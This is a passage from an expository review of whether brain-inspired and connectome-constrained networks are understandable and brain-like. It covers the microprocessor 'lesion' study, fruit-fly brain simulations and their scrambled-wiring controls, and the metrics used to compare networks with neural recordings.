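Resembling a brain cannot make a network understandable, because scientists do not understand brains. This objection applies to the many networks described so far that gain some credibility from that resemblance. Biologists mapped the worm's nervous system in 1986. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time, recorded how the others responded, and found that the wiring predicted the responses poorly.

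Copying a system does not explain how it works, although experimenters can record from the copy and alter it far more easily. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined researchers with complete access to a computer. One measures voltages on the motherboard, another films its heat, and a third collects computers that have been hit with hammers. They learn facts, such as that a display needs a video card, but never learn how the computer works. Brown concluded that neuroscience lacks a shared theory of mechanisms and that more measurements alone will not supply one.

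### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in Atari's early game console. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect, and built a simulator that gives the state of each one. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as if they were three behaviours of an animal.

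Engineers can explain this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers or combines them in an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least part of this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording imitated brain lesions by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. About 1,565 of these lesions had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped exactly one. Calling one of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because the transistors perform simple general functions, such as part of an addition. A different selection of games would probably have produced a different list of single-game transistors.

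The other methods also found patterns.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including ones that store state and ones that invert signals | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves, which plot switching rate against the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | The tuned examples do not directly control brightness |
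| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs, strong across the group, as in real neurons | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | A map of influences between regions | Some influences are real, others are missing or false |
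| Compressing all activity into six signals | Some signals track the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Several of these findings are true. The map of influences correctly showed registers affecting the accumulator, the register that holds arithmetic results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. The six compressed signals looked meaningful partly because Jonas and Kording could compare them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and nobody has such a list for a brain. They judged the results poor because none of the methods revealed the hierarchy or explained how any module turns its inputs into outputs.

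Unlike a chip, a brain is made of neurons, which are slow and noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than a transistor. It also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502. Jonas and Kording accept these differences as a reason for caution, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain. However, the chip's lesion map may be a poor guide to an animal's, because removing a single transistor stopped every game from running in 44% of cases, whereas most nervous systems tolerate the loss of one cell.

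Another reply is that the experiments were crude. The researchers only ran the games' startup and did not control which instructions the chip executed. If it had only been adding, the lesions might have identified the adder. Jonas and Kording make this point themselves, and also say that someone who already suspected the chip had adders could have looked for them. Newer work on artificial networks follows this advice, and Gao and colleagues' account of how a language model closes a quotation is close to an engineer's account of an adder.

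The study therefore shows that standard methods can return plausible, partly correct results without explaining a system. It does not show that wiring diagrams are useless, because Jonas and Kording could not have simulated the chip without its complete wiring and exact knowledge of how a transistor behaves. Fly researchers have since tried the same approach while knowing much less about how the parts behave.

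### A spiking model of the fly's brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a map of the fruit fly's central brain into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The number of synapses between each pair of cells came from the map. The sign of each connection, excitatory or inhibitory, came from software that predicts a cell's chemical transmitter from the microscope images. The team did not train the network. They assumed that every neuron has the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants, taken from earlier studies, and that none fires without input.

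The team set only one number itself, the strength of a single synapse. It chose 0.275 millivolts so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing cells drove MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube, at about 80% of its maximum rate. When a spike arrives, the receiving cell's voltage starts moving towards a level above rest equal to 0.275 mV times the number of synapses in the connection. That level decays back to rest with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage follows it with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so the voltage rises by only about 16% of the initial level. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so one spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses. Weaker inputs have to add up to reach the threshold.

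They then activated or silenced cells in the model and used light to do the same in living flies. For 106 types of cell in the feeding region, they predicted whether activating the type would make the fly lift its feeding tube. The model predicted that 11 would, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 also did. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, but always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 87%. Its detection of 10 of the 14 effective types, with one false alarm, is more informative. Of all 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without this screen.

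Some of the model's predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e taste cells help attract flies to low salt, but the model predicted that they would inhibit feeding, though less strongly than bitter-sensing cells do. In flies, activating Ir94e cells reduced the response to weak sugar but did not eliminate the response to strong sugar, while activating bitter cells eliminated both. Two groups of touch sensors connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, so the map alone might suggest that both activate it. The simulation predicted that only the first group would, and recordings matched this prediction. In the model, three inhibitory cells block the second group's signal, but no one has tested this in a fly.

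The model's failures follow from its assumptions. Activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its feeding tube, perhaps because Phantom silences another inhibitory cell. Neurons in the model are silent until something drives them, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also assumes that the transmitter glutamate is inhibitory, which the wiring alone cannot establish. Making glutamate excitatory in the model removed the inhibition by bitter and Ir94e cells and raised the rate of false alarms in the screen from 1% to 16%.

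### A visual system trained to detect motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Many neurons there do not spike, so the model's units pass on graded signals. The team combined wiring maps of small patches into one repeating pattern and tiled it across the eye, which gave 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

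The map determined which cells connect and the relative strength of connections between the same two types. Studies of transmitters and receptors determined whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. That left 734 unknown numbers: a time constant and resting voltage for each cell type, and one synapse strength for each pair of connected types. The team found them by training the network with backpropagation to estimate the direction and speed of movement in film clips. They used no recordings from neurons in training, so they could compare the finished model with 26 earlier studies that had made such recordings.

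They trained 50 versions and examined the ten that did the task best. The median prediction of these ten was correct for all 32 cell types already known to respond more to light or more to darkness. The best single version got 30 right. The model also reproduced the fly's motion-detecting cells. T4 cells respond to bright edges moving in one direction, and T5 cells do the same for dark edges.

Differences in input timing explain the T4 result. A T4 cell that prefers upward motion receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from above it. When an edge moves up, it reaches the centre first, and the inhibition arrives too late to cancel the response. When an edge moves down, it triggers the inhibition first, so the inhibition coincides with the excitation and cancels the response. This mechanism agrees with measurements in flies.

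An untrained model with the real wiring and random values for the unknown numbers still predicted well whether cells preferred light or dark, but not which direction of motion they preferred. When the team kept only the connections between cell types and discarded the detail of individual cells, the trained networks predicted activity poorly.

The full wiring and the task together did not determine which direction of motion a cell preferred. Among the 50 trained versions, the T4 cells that prefer upward motion in a real fly preferred it in one group, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. The correct group had only a slightly lower average task error (5.297) than the other two (5.316 and 5.357). Knowing the cells' preference from recordings was enough to choose the correct group and also to correct the predictions for two types of input cell.

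Lappalainen and colleagues argue that their method works because each neuron connects to few others, which leaves fewer possible solutions. They tested this on small artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. Retrained copies that were given only which units connect matched the original units' responses with a median correlation of 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When the copies were also given approximate connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

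### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to groom, and eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal", as Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team joined the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues and to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the brain model receives signals from the body and sends commands back. A few of the brain model's neurons act as controls, two for steering, one for forward speed and others for grooming and feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. Separate controllers,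 trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into leg movements. The company calls the visual signals "decorative" because they barely influence behaviour. It also states that the work does not prove that structure alone can produce a fly's behaviour.

Critics objected to the announcement more than to the engineering. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warned of "Science by Press Release", and Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asked for data and noted that the system appeared to have no model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the visual model, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the system is "not a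 full blown copy of a fly".

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made the same criticism with a deliberately mismatched model. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly body through networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful movements. The simulated fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The trained networks can evidently produce walking whatever brain they are connected to. The paper suggests that a random network would work just as well, and reviewers asked the team to test this. One reviewer added that the worm's circuits do produce rhythms, which might help with walking but not with a task such as visual navigation.

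A simulated animal can move in a lifelike way without a wiring diagram. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained on recordings of real flies. Other teams build the fly's wiring into a controller and then train it, as in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). To show that the real wiring helps, researchers have to compare such a controller with one whose wiring is scrambled.

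### Controls with scrambled wiring

Comparing a network with a scrambled version of itself tests whether the wiring matters, but the result depends on what the scrambling preserves. Shiu and colleagues shuffled their connection strengths, keeping only the overall distribution. Sugar input drove MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths but in only 1 of 100 shuffled ones. This is a weak test because the shuffle destroys almost all structure, and the team had set the synapse strength to make this pathway work in the real network.

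A stricter method swaps the targets of two connections. If A connects to B and C to D, the swap connects A to D and C to B. Every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs, but its partners change. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, summarise earlier work in which connectome wiring seemed to help trained networks, but the advantage largely disappeared when the networks were compared with controls that preserved these numbers.

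Guan and colleagues modelled the leg circuits of two male flies, using about 10,000 graded units for each fly and setting connection strengths directly from synapse counts. They scrambled the networks in six ways, some of which also preserved the number of connections between leg segments or between groups of cells with a common developmental origin. They ran the same search over three overall settings for every network, real or scrambled, and then activated two neurons that make a real fly walk.

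Many scrambled networks were as rhythmic as the real one, but none coordinated opposing muscles as well. In the first fly, 9 of the 30 scrambled networks were at least as rhythmic as the real network, and in the second fly 14 were. The team also scored how well opposing muscles alternate, where 1 would mean perfect alternation in every pair and negative values mean that the muscles contract together. The first fly's real network scored 0.31 and its best scrambled one 0.14. For the second fly, the scores were 0.17 and 0.08.

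They also found the reason, which is that in the real wiring, a neuron that excites one muscle group tends to inhibit the opposing group through an intermediate cell. The physiologist Charles Sherrington proposed this arrangement more than a century ago. When the team swapped inputs between opposing groups, the score fell below zero, although the rhythm survived. Swaps within a group preserved 81% to 96% of the score. A later version of the experiment that kept the strength of each motor neuron's input nearly constant gave the same result, although the second fly's results missed some of the criteria the team had set in advance. The result comes from a model without a body and depends on glutamate being inhibitory. In shorter preliminary runs with excitatory glutamate, the real wiring lost its advantage over some of the scrambled networks.

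*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiking network of 172,433 neurons that covers a female fly's brain and nerve cord and controls a simulated body. The network uses the neuron settings from Shiu and colleagues unchanged, with no training. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. With its wiring scrambled as a control, it reached 18%, and a random walk at the same speed reached about 7%.

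The gap is large, but the network contributes less to it than it appears to. A hand-written rule turns the fly towards the side where the odour is stronger, and the network sets the strength of that turn. The strength depends on the balance between brain cells that promote approach and cells that promote avoidance, and it was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the scrambled wiring. When the team replaced the network's value with a constant of 1.44, a fly without the brain region that produces the signal found all three sources in a test arena, and a fly with scrambled wiring found 2.55 on average. The real wiring therefore produces a strong "approach" signal, which the scrambled wiring does not, but the hand-written rule steers the fly. Minnick and colleagues say that their results do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

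Their tests without the simulated body are better evidence about wiring. They took 15 pathways with known roles, set success criteria in advance, and stimulated each pathway in the real and scrambled networks. Seven passed, including those for tasting sugar, detecting looming objects and grooming with the front legs. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input synapses. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to activate its motor neuron, because in a real fly the two cells are also joined by an electrical junction that the map omits. Adding a connection by hand fixed this. Two of the seven successes, both for steering, raised activity in the legs on the expected side, but in the simulated body this turns the fly the wrong way. In a walking fly, one of these steering neurons works partly by reducing ongoing activity, which the model lacks.

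### Which cells matter, and why

In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and some 500 million synapses. They had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. Zhuokun Ding, Andreas Tolias and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even among pairs whose branches pass close enough to do so. This statistical rule relates wiring to function, but it does not explain what the cortex does with the videos. The map also covers too little of the brain to follow a signal from the eye to a movement.

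The fly models go further by predicting what happens when someone activates or silences a particular cell. Sebastian Seung told The Transmitter that having the connectome has cut years from the search for neurons behind a given behaviour. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used wiring without any simulation to predict that six types of cell in the fly's visual system help it see shapes, a prediction that experiments can now test. John Tuthill, a co-author of the sphinx paper, cautioned in the same Transmitter article that most published models have predicted simple functions that were already explained by recordings.

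A simulation that predicts correctly can be as hard to understand as the brain it copies. To find the cells behind the feeding response, Shiu and colleagues had to activate and silence the model's neurons one at a time, as they would in an animal. They found 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can drive MN9, and 14 of these were also necessary for a normal response. Experimenters can use this list to choose targets, but it does not explain how the circuit weighs sugar against bitterness. Similarly, the lesions on the microprocessor identified parts that mattered but did not reveal how the chip adds.

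The accounts of the motion detector and the opposing leg muscles are closer to an engineer's explanation, because a person can state each one in a sentence or two and use it to predict what a change in the wiring would do. In both cases, the researchers already knew what the circuit was for. Lappalainen and colleagues could train their network only because decades of experiments had shown that these cells detect motion. For much of the brain, nobody knows which task to train a network on.

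## How likeness to a brain is measured, and how these networks score

Lappalainen and colleagues could check their model of the fly's visual system against recordings because each unit stood for a known type of cell. The units of most networks can't be matched to cells this way. Nobody can say which unit of an image classifier corresponds to a particular neuron in a monkey, and a layer may have tens of thousands of units where the experimenters recorded from 168 neurons. Researchers therefore compare whole populations of units and neurons, or compare only the behaviour of the two systems.

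### Regression, similarity patterns and behaviour

The most common approach is to predict each recorded neuron from the network. Researchers show the same images to the animal and the network, then fit a weighted sum of one layer's activities, u₁ to uₙ, to the neuron's responses:

predicted response = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Researchers test the fitted weights on images left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over neurons. The score would mean nothing without the held-out images, because a layer with three units can almost always reproduce a neuron's responses to three images exactly, whatever the network has learned. Researchers usually repeat the fit for every layer and report the best result.

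Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain without fitting the responses of one to the other. Suppose three neurons respond to a picture of a dog with 9, 5 and 1 spikes, to a wolf with 7, 8 and 3, and to a car with 1, 4 and 10. The dissimilarity of two pictures is 1 minus the correlation between their lists of responses. For the dog and the wolf, the correlation is 0.76, so the dissimilarity is 0.24. The researcher calculates the dissimilarity of every pair of pictures for the neurons, then does the same for the network, which can have any number of units. RSA compares only how the pairs rank from least to most dissimilar in each.

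| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Dog and car | 1.98 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Wolf and car | 1.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RSA score | – | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Network A gets a perfect score because it puts the pairs in the same order as the brain, although its numbers are quite different from the brain's. Network B may be sorting pictures by background, since the dog and the car are both on a road. Three pictures make a poor test because a random ordering of their three pairs would match the brain's one time in six. A mouse dataset with 118 pictures gives 6,903 pairs.

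Behavioural measures compare choices or errors. In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one that least belongs. A network's similarities, S, yield a prediction:

probability of picking a = e^S(b,c) / [e^S(a,b) + e^S(a,c) + e^S(b,c)].

If the dog and the wolf have a similarity of 2 and the other pairs 0.5, the network predicts that a person will pick the car as the odd one out 69% of the time. People are about as consistent with each other. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) report a 67.8% chance that one person's choice matches the majority's.

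### Noise and differences between animals

A neuron's response varies even when the same picture is shown again, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. To estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, researchers split the repeated presentations into halves and measure how well the responses in the two halves agree. Feather and colleagues divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, one for the neuron's responses and one for the fitted mapping. With reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, the divisor is 0.72, and a raw correlation of 0.54 becomes 0.75.

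A second animal's brain would not score 1, so a model's corrected score of 0.75 may leave less to explain than it seems to. If researchers apply the same procedure to the second animal's neurons and get 0.80, the model's score is only about 6% lower, and the dataset has little power left to separate good models from better ones.

According to Feather and colleagues, ordinary networks already reach about 90% of the between-subject level on standard recordings from the monkey's inferotemporal cortex (IT), which handles object recognition, and on brain scans of people viewing natural images. They come almost as close for the mouse's visual cortex. They fall far short for a frontal area of the monkey's brain, and a clear gap remains for human hearing and language. Feather and colleagues conclude that, in the areas where networks already score well, researchers need harder benchmarks more than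 small gains on the old ones.

### How a high score can mislead

Regression can recover a feature that no single unit represents. Suppose a neuron responds to an object's size, one unit of a network responds to size plus brightness, and another responds to brightness alone. Weights of 1 and −1 on these units predict the neuron perfectly. More varied features allow more such combinations, so a network may score well because its features are varied rather than because they match the brain's. Researchers dispute how much this matters for neural data. Feather and colleagues cite work on several brain areas in which the number of independent dimensions in a network's activity did not by itself predict its score.

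Avitan and Golan used simulation to test whether behavioural data can identify the network that produced them. They fitted each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million odd-one-out choices made by people, using a matrix of weights to remix the network's features, and made each fitted network as inconsistent as people are. They then generated artificial choices from one network, fitted all 20 to those choices in the usual way, and checked whether the network that had generated the choices predicted them best.

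With a few thousand simulated choices, the comparison identified the network that had generated them less than 20% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. The rate was still below 50% with 100,000 choices and below 80% with 4.2 million. The mistakes were systematic. A version of ResNet-50 that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions often scored highest on data that other networks had generated. Cutting every network to 500 features did not help. Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify, but it also predicted people's real choices less well. Avitan and Golan caution that they simulated only behaviour, so the size of the problem in neural data is unknown. Real experiments are harder in one respect, because the true model, the brain, is not among the candidates.

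Rankings also change with the measure. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024 thesis work) tested networks as models of neurons in MT, a motion-sensitive area of the monkey's brain. Regression hardly separated the different designs, but a score that also reflects how few of a network's units each neuron depends on separated them consistently. Mineault and colleagues point out that networks trained without labels account for activity in the visual cortex as well as networks trained with them, which makes it hard to infer the brain's own learning goal from the scores. Feather and colleagues reply that different measures usually agree on the large trends. Meenakshi Khosla, one of Feather's coauthors, also wrote a 2024 study with Ansh Soni and Konrad Kording whose title says that conclusions about alignment are "profoundly impacted" by the measure.

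A model can predict neural responses very well even when its internal activity differs from the brain's. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined one of the best available predictors of the mouse's visual responses, a network trained on the MICrONS recordings. They showed it moving gratings and flow patterns and grouped its units by their responses, as physiologists do with cells. Some units in the early layers stayed active throughout every stimulus and preferred none of them, unlike any cells in the mouse's retina. Near the output, the network had many groups of almost identical units, which it combined to approximate the variety of real neurons. Before the recurrent stage in the middle of the network, activity did not develop over time as it does in the visual cortex, and from that stage onwards it roughly did. The final output had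 the smooth range of response types found in the cortex, but far more of its units responded only briefly.

### As alike as two animals

The "NeuroAI Turing test" that Feather and colleagues propose uses the between-animal ceiling as its pass mark. The researcher picks a measure and computes the distances between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole organism must pass on behaviour as well as internal activity, while a model of one brain area can be tested on that area alone.

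A model passes when the test finds no difference, so the test is easier to pass with less data. With three animals and a symmetric measure, each set has only three distances. A two-sided rank-sum test comparing three distances with three cannot give a p-value below 0.1, so every model would pass at the usual 5% level and could fail only on the comparison of averages. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that limited data make the test lenient, and recommend measuring how agreement between animals grows as experimenters add neurons, images and repeats.

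Their proposal leaves the choice of measure open. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, try to settle it with data from animals. They look for the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then use that set to compare models with brains. Matching single neurons one to one is too strict, because even two healthy animals fail to match, while a very flexible mapping makes different brain areas look alike.

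They score this balance for each area with

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects and b the average dissimilarity to different areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, s is 0.6. Under a mapping so strict that nothing matches well, a might be 0.8 and b 0.9, which gives only 0.11.

In networks trained from different random starts, the summed inputs to the units in one network were almost a linear function of those in another. The outputs were not, because each unit applies a nonlinear function to its summed input. Inverting that function, fitting a linear mapping and reapplying the function predicted one network from another much better than plain regression did. An approximate version of this method also did best on recordings from 31 mice. On human brain scans, plain regression did at least as well, perhaps because a scan pools too many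 cells for the nonlinearity to show. In all three cases, one-to-one style matching did worst, both at predicting responses and at distinguishing areas.

Thobani and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction and correct identification do not have to conflict. This seems to contradict Avitan and Golan, but the two results concern different tasks. Thobani and colleagues' task, telling one visual area from another, is easier than Avitan and Golan's, telling apart 20 networks all trained on photographs.

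Their other recommendation is to map in both directions. A network with features that no brain has can still predict a brain well, but the brain cannot predict those features. In one test, regression from brain to model clearly separated networks whose neighbouring units respond alike from networks without this arrangement, while regression from model to brain hardly distinguished them. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) adds a check that works with any measure, comparing the pattern of a model's scores across brain regions with the pattern that another brain produces.

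### Spiking and convolutional networks against the visual cortex

The main evidence that spikes make a network more brain-like comes from *Deep Spiking Neural Networks with High Representation Similarity Model Visual Pathways* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023). They compared SEW ResNet, a spiking version of the standard image network ResNet, with ordinary ResNets of the same depth and almost the same layout. All the networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the spiking ones ran for four time steps with units that do not leak.

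The team compared networks with three sets of brain recordings using regression, RSA and SVCCA. SVCCA reduces the network's activity and the recordings to 40 dimensions each, finds weighted sums of each that rise and fall together, and averages their correlations. To score a network, the team took the score of its best layer for each brain area and averaged these over areas.

The spiking networks scored 6.6% higher on average. With that gain, the spiking counterpart of a ResNet that scored 0.40 would score about 0.43. The table shows which of the nine comparisons were statistically significant, with p-values from paired tests on about five pairs of networks.

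| Recordings | Regression | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, six visual areas, 118 photographs | Spiking ahead (p = 0.002) | Spiking ahead (p = 0.004) | Spiking ahead (p = 0.002) |
| Macaque face area, 2,100 faces | Spiking ahead (p = 0.002) | Spiking ahead (p = 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.327) |
| Macaque areas V4 and IT, 3,200 artificial scenes | Spiking ahead (p = 0.019) | Spiking ahead (p = 0.028) | No clear difference (p = 0.079) |

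Both unclear results come from RSA, the only one of the three measures that involves no fitting or reduction of the data. On the faces, ordinary ResNets with 50 and 101 layers scored higher than their spiking versions under RSA. The full ranking of 81 models also changed with the measure. Two wide spiking networks ranked first and second on the faces under regression and SVCCA, but a vision transformer and an ordinary convolutional network led by a large margin under RSA.

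Feather and colleagues, by contrast, write that spiking networks "often underperform", but they give no figures or source, so it is unclear which networks they meant. Many spiking networks are small or learn by local rules, and would do badly against a modern image classifier. Huang and colleagues tested large ones trained with surrogate gradients and compared them with ordinary networks of the same design. Huang and colleagues did not report how well one animal's cortex matches another's, so their scores do not show whether any network comes close to the Turing-test standard.

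A follow-up by the same group gives a better clue to the disagreement. In *Long-Range Feedback Spiking Network Captures Dynamic and Static Representations*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) used movies instead of still pictures, with recordings from the same six areas of the mouse brain. They adapted RSA to sequences by comparing each frame with all later ones, and built a spiking network in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones. The networks in the table were all trained on video clips of human actions.

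| Network | Spikes | Recurrent connections | 30-second movie | 120-second movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network with feedback | Yes | Yes | 0.520 | 0.283 |
| The same without spikes | No | Yes | 0.498 | – |
| CORnet, a model of the visual cortex | No | Yes | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| SEW ResNet | Yes | No | 0.452 | 0.094 |
| Agreement between two halves of the recordings | – | – | 0.821 | 0.616 |

SEW ResNet had beaten ordinary ResNets on still pictures, but it scored lower than CORnet on both movies, and less than half as high on the longer one. Whether spiking networks underperform therefore depends on the network they are compared with and on what the animal was watching. A feedforward spiking network has some memory in its voltages, but evidently not the kind a mouse uses to follow a two-minute movie.

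Adding feedback restored the lead. On the shorter movie, removing the feedback lowered the score by 0.068, training on clips of unrelated frames instead of continuous clips lowered it by 0.050, and removing the spikes lowered it by 0.022. Removing the spikes also removed the units' voltages, so part of the 0.022 may come from losing the units' memory rather than their all-or-nothing signals. The best network scored 63% of the agreement between two halves of the recordings on the shorter movie and 46% on the longer one.

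Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks for fMRI-Based Visual Semantic Decoding*, ran a close variant of the original comparison on people, using a ResNet and SEW ResNets with 18 layers. They predicted network features from brain activity, rather than the reverse. From brain scans of people looking at photographs, they predicted the 512 features that each network computes just before its final classification, then fed the predicted features to the network's own classifier. On one dataset, classification accuracy was 18% with the ordinary network's features and 44% with the best spiking features.

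Zhang and colleagues also report that the prediction error fell from 0.7707 to 0.0282, but these numbers are hard to compare because each network's error is in its own units. If the error is a mean of squares, spiking features with a range about five times smaller would account for the entire 27-fold drop. Accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on those units. Even so, features that are easy to predict from a scan are not necessarily the brain's features. They average the spiking features over time steps, which produces something close to a rounded number. A quantized ResNet might be just as easy to predict, but their only non-spiking baseline is a standard ResNet with graded activity.

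### Front ends, ears and cortical maps

Other borrowings from biology have clearer effects. Feather and colleagues give two examples, one from vision and one from hearing.

Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues (2020) noticed that image networks with a layer resembling the monkey's primary visual cortex (V1) were harder to fool with adversarial images. They therefore built a model of V1 and put it in front of ordinary networks. The model starts with a bank of filters that respond to edges, with orientations and sizes chosen to match measurements from V1. It passes the filters' outputs through the response curves of two kinds of V1 cell, then adds random noise that grows with the response, as the variation in a neuron's spike count does. The filters stay fixed while the rest of the network trains.

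The hybrid networks kept most of their accuracy on clean photographs. On a combined test of adversarial attacks and ordinary corruptions such as blur, they beat the networks they were built from by 18%, and the best existing defences by 3%. Removing parts of the front end showed that each contributed to the robustness. The front end imitates the variability of spike counts, but the network passes on graded numbers and does not produce spikes over time.

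In a similar study of hearing, Mark Saddler, Ray Gonzalez and Josh McDermott (2021) trained ordinary networks to estimate the pitch of natural sounds from the output of a detailed model of the inner ear. The best networks made many of the same judgements as human listeners. This human-like behaviour disappeared when the researchers trained the networks on unnatural sounds, or when they changed the simulated ear so that it no longer preserved the fine timing of the sound wave. In a real ear, the timing of nerve spikes carries that detail, so the experiment is good evidence that spike timing matters for pitch, even though the networks themselves had no spiking units.

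The layout of the cortex is a third source of ideas. Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex tend to respond to similar things, which produces maps of preferred orientations in V1 and patches for faces further along. Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TDSNNs*, gave spiking networks such a layout by assigning each unit a position on a virtual sheet and adding a penalty to the training:

penalty = ½ × (1 − correlation between similarity of response and closeness on the sheet).

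The penalty is 0 when the closest units respond most alike and ½ when position and response are unrelated. One version uses firing rates, and another uses nearly simultaneous spikes. The trained networks developed pinwheel-shaped orientation maps like those in V1, and patches for object categories in later layers. The orientation maps result partly from the set-up, because the team had first rearranged the units to bring together those that responded alike to striped patterns.

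Zhou and colleagues report that the layout did not reduce their networks' accuracy on ImageNet, whereas the best earlier ordinary network of this type lost 3%. They also report that their networks are more brain-like than ordinary ones with a similar layout. Ordinary networks benefit from the layout too. When Thobani and colleagues mapped human brain scans onto them, those trained with a moderate penalty of this kind were the most brain-like.

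### When better vision models stop resembling the brain

For about a decade, networks that recognised objects better also predicted activity in the visual cortex better. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) use three kinds of evidence to show that this relationship no longer holds.

The first kind comes from Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that compares models with recordings from many experiments. Scores for the monkey's IT cortex rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the best models explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, the best scores fell. The model at the turning point, VOneGRCNN, is a recurrent convolutional network with a V1 front end of the kind Dapello and colleagues introduced.

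Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal in recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes. They tested several hundred image networks from a public library, of which 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019 designed for phones. Accuracy and the amount of training data correlated with likeness to IT among the less accurate half of the networks, but among the more accurate half, none of the design choices they examined did, including size, training data and whether the network was a transformer.

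The remaining evidence compares the parts of a picture that people and networks use to recognise objects. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the regions that helped them recognise an object, and the researchers compared these with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest match was an ordinary network trained on adversarial images, which captured about half of the variation in the regions people marked. More accurate networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and watermarks.

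Not everyone describes the trend as a decline. Mineault and colleagues say that scaling up networks modestly improves neural alignment, and Feather and colleagues describe scores that have levelled off or fallen, depending on the dataset. Regression scores can miss real differences between models, so a flat curve might also reflect a limitation of the measure. The ClickMe result is harder to explain that way because it doesn't use a fitted mapping.

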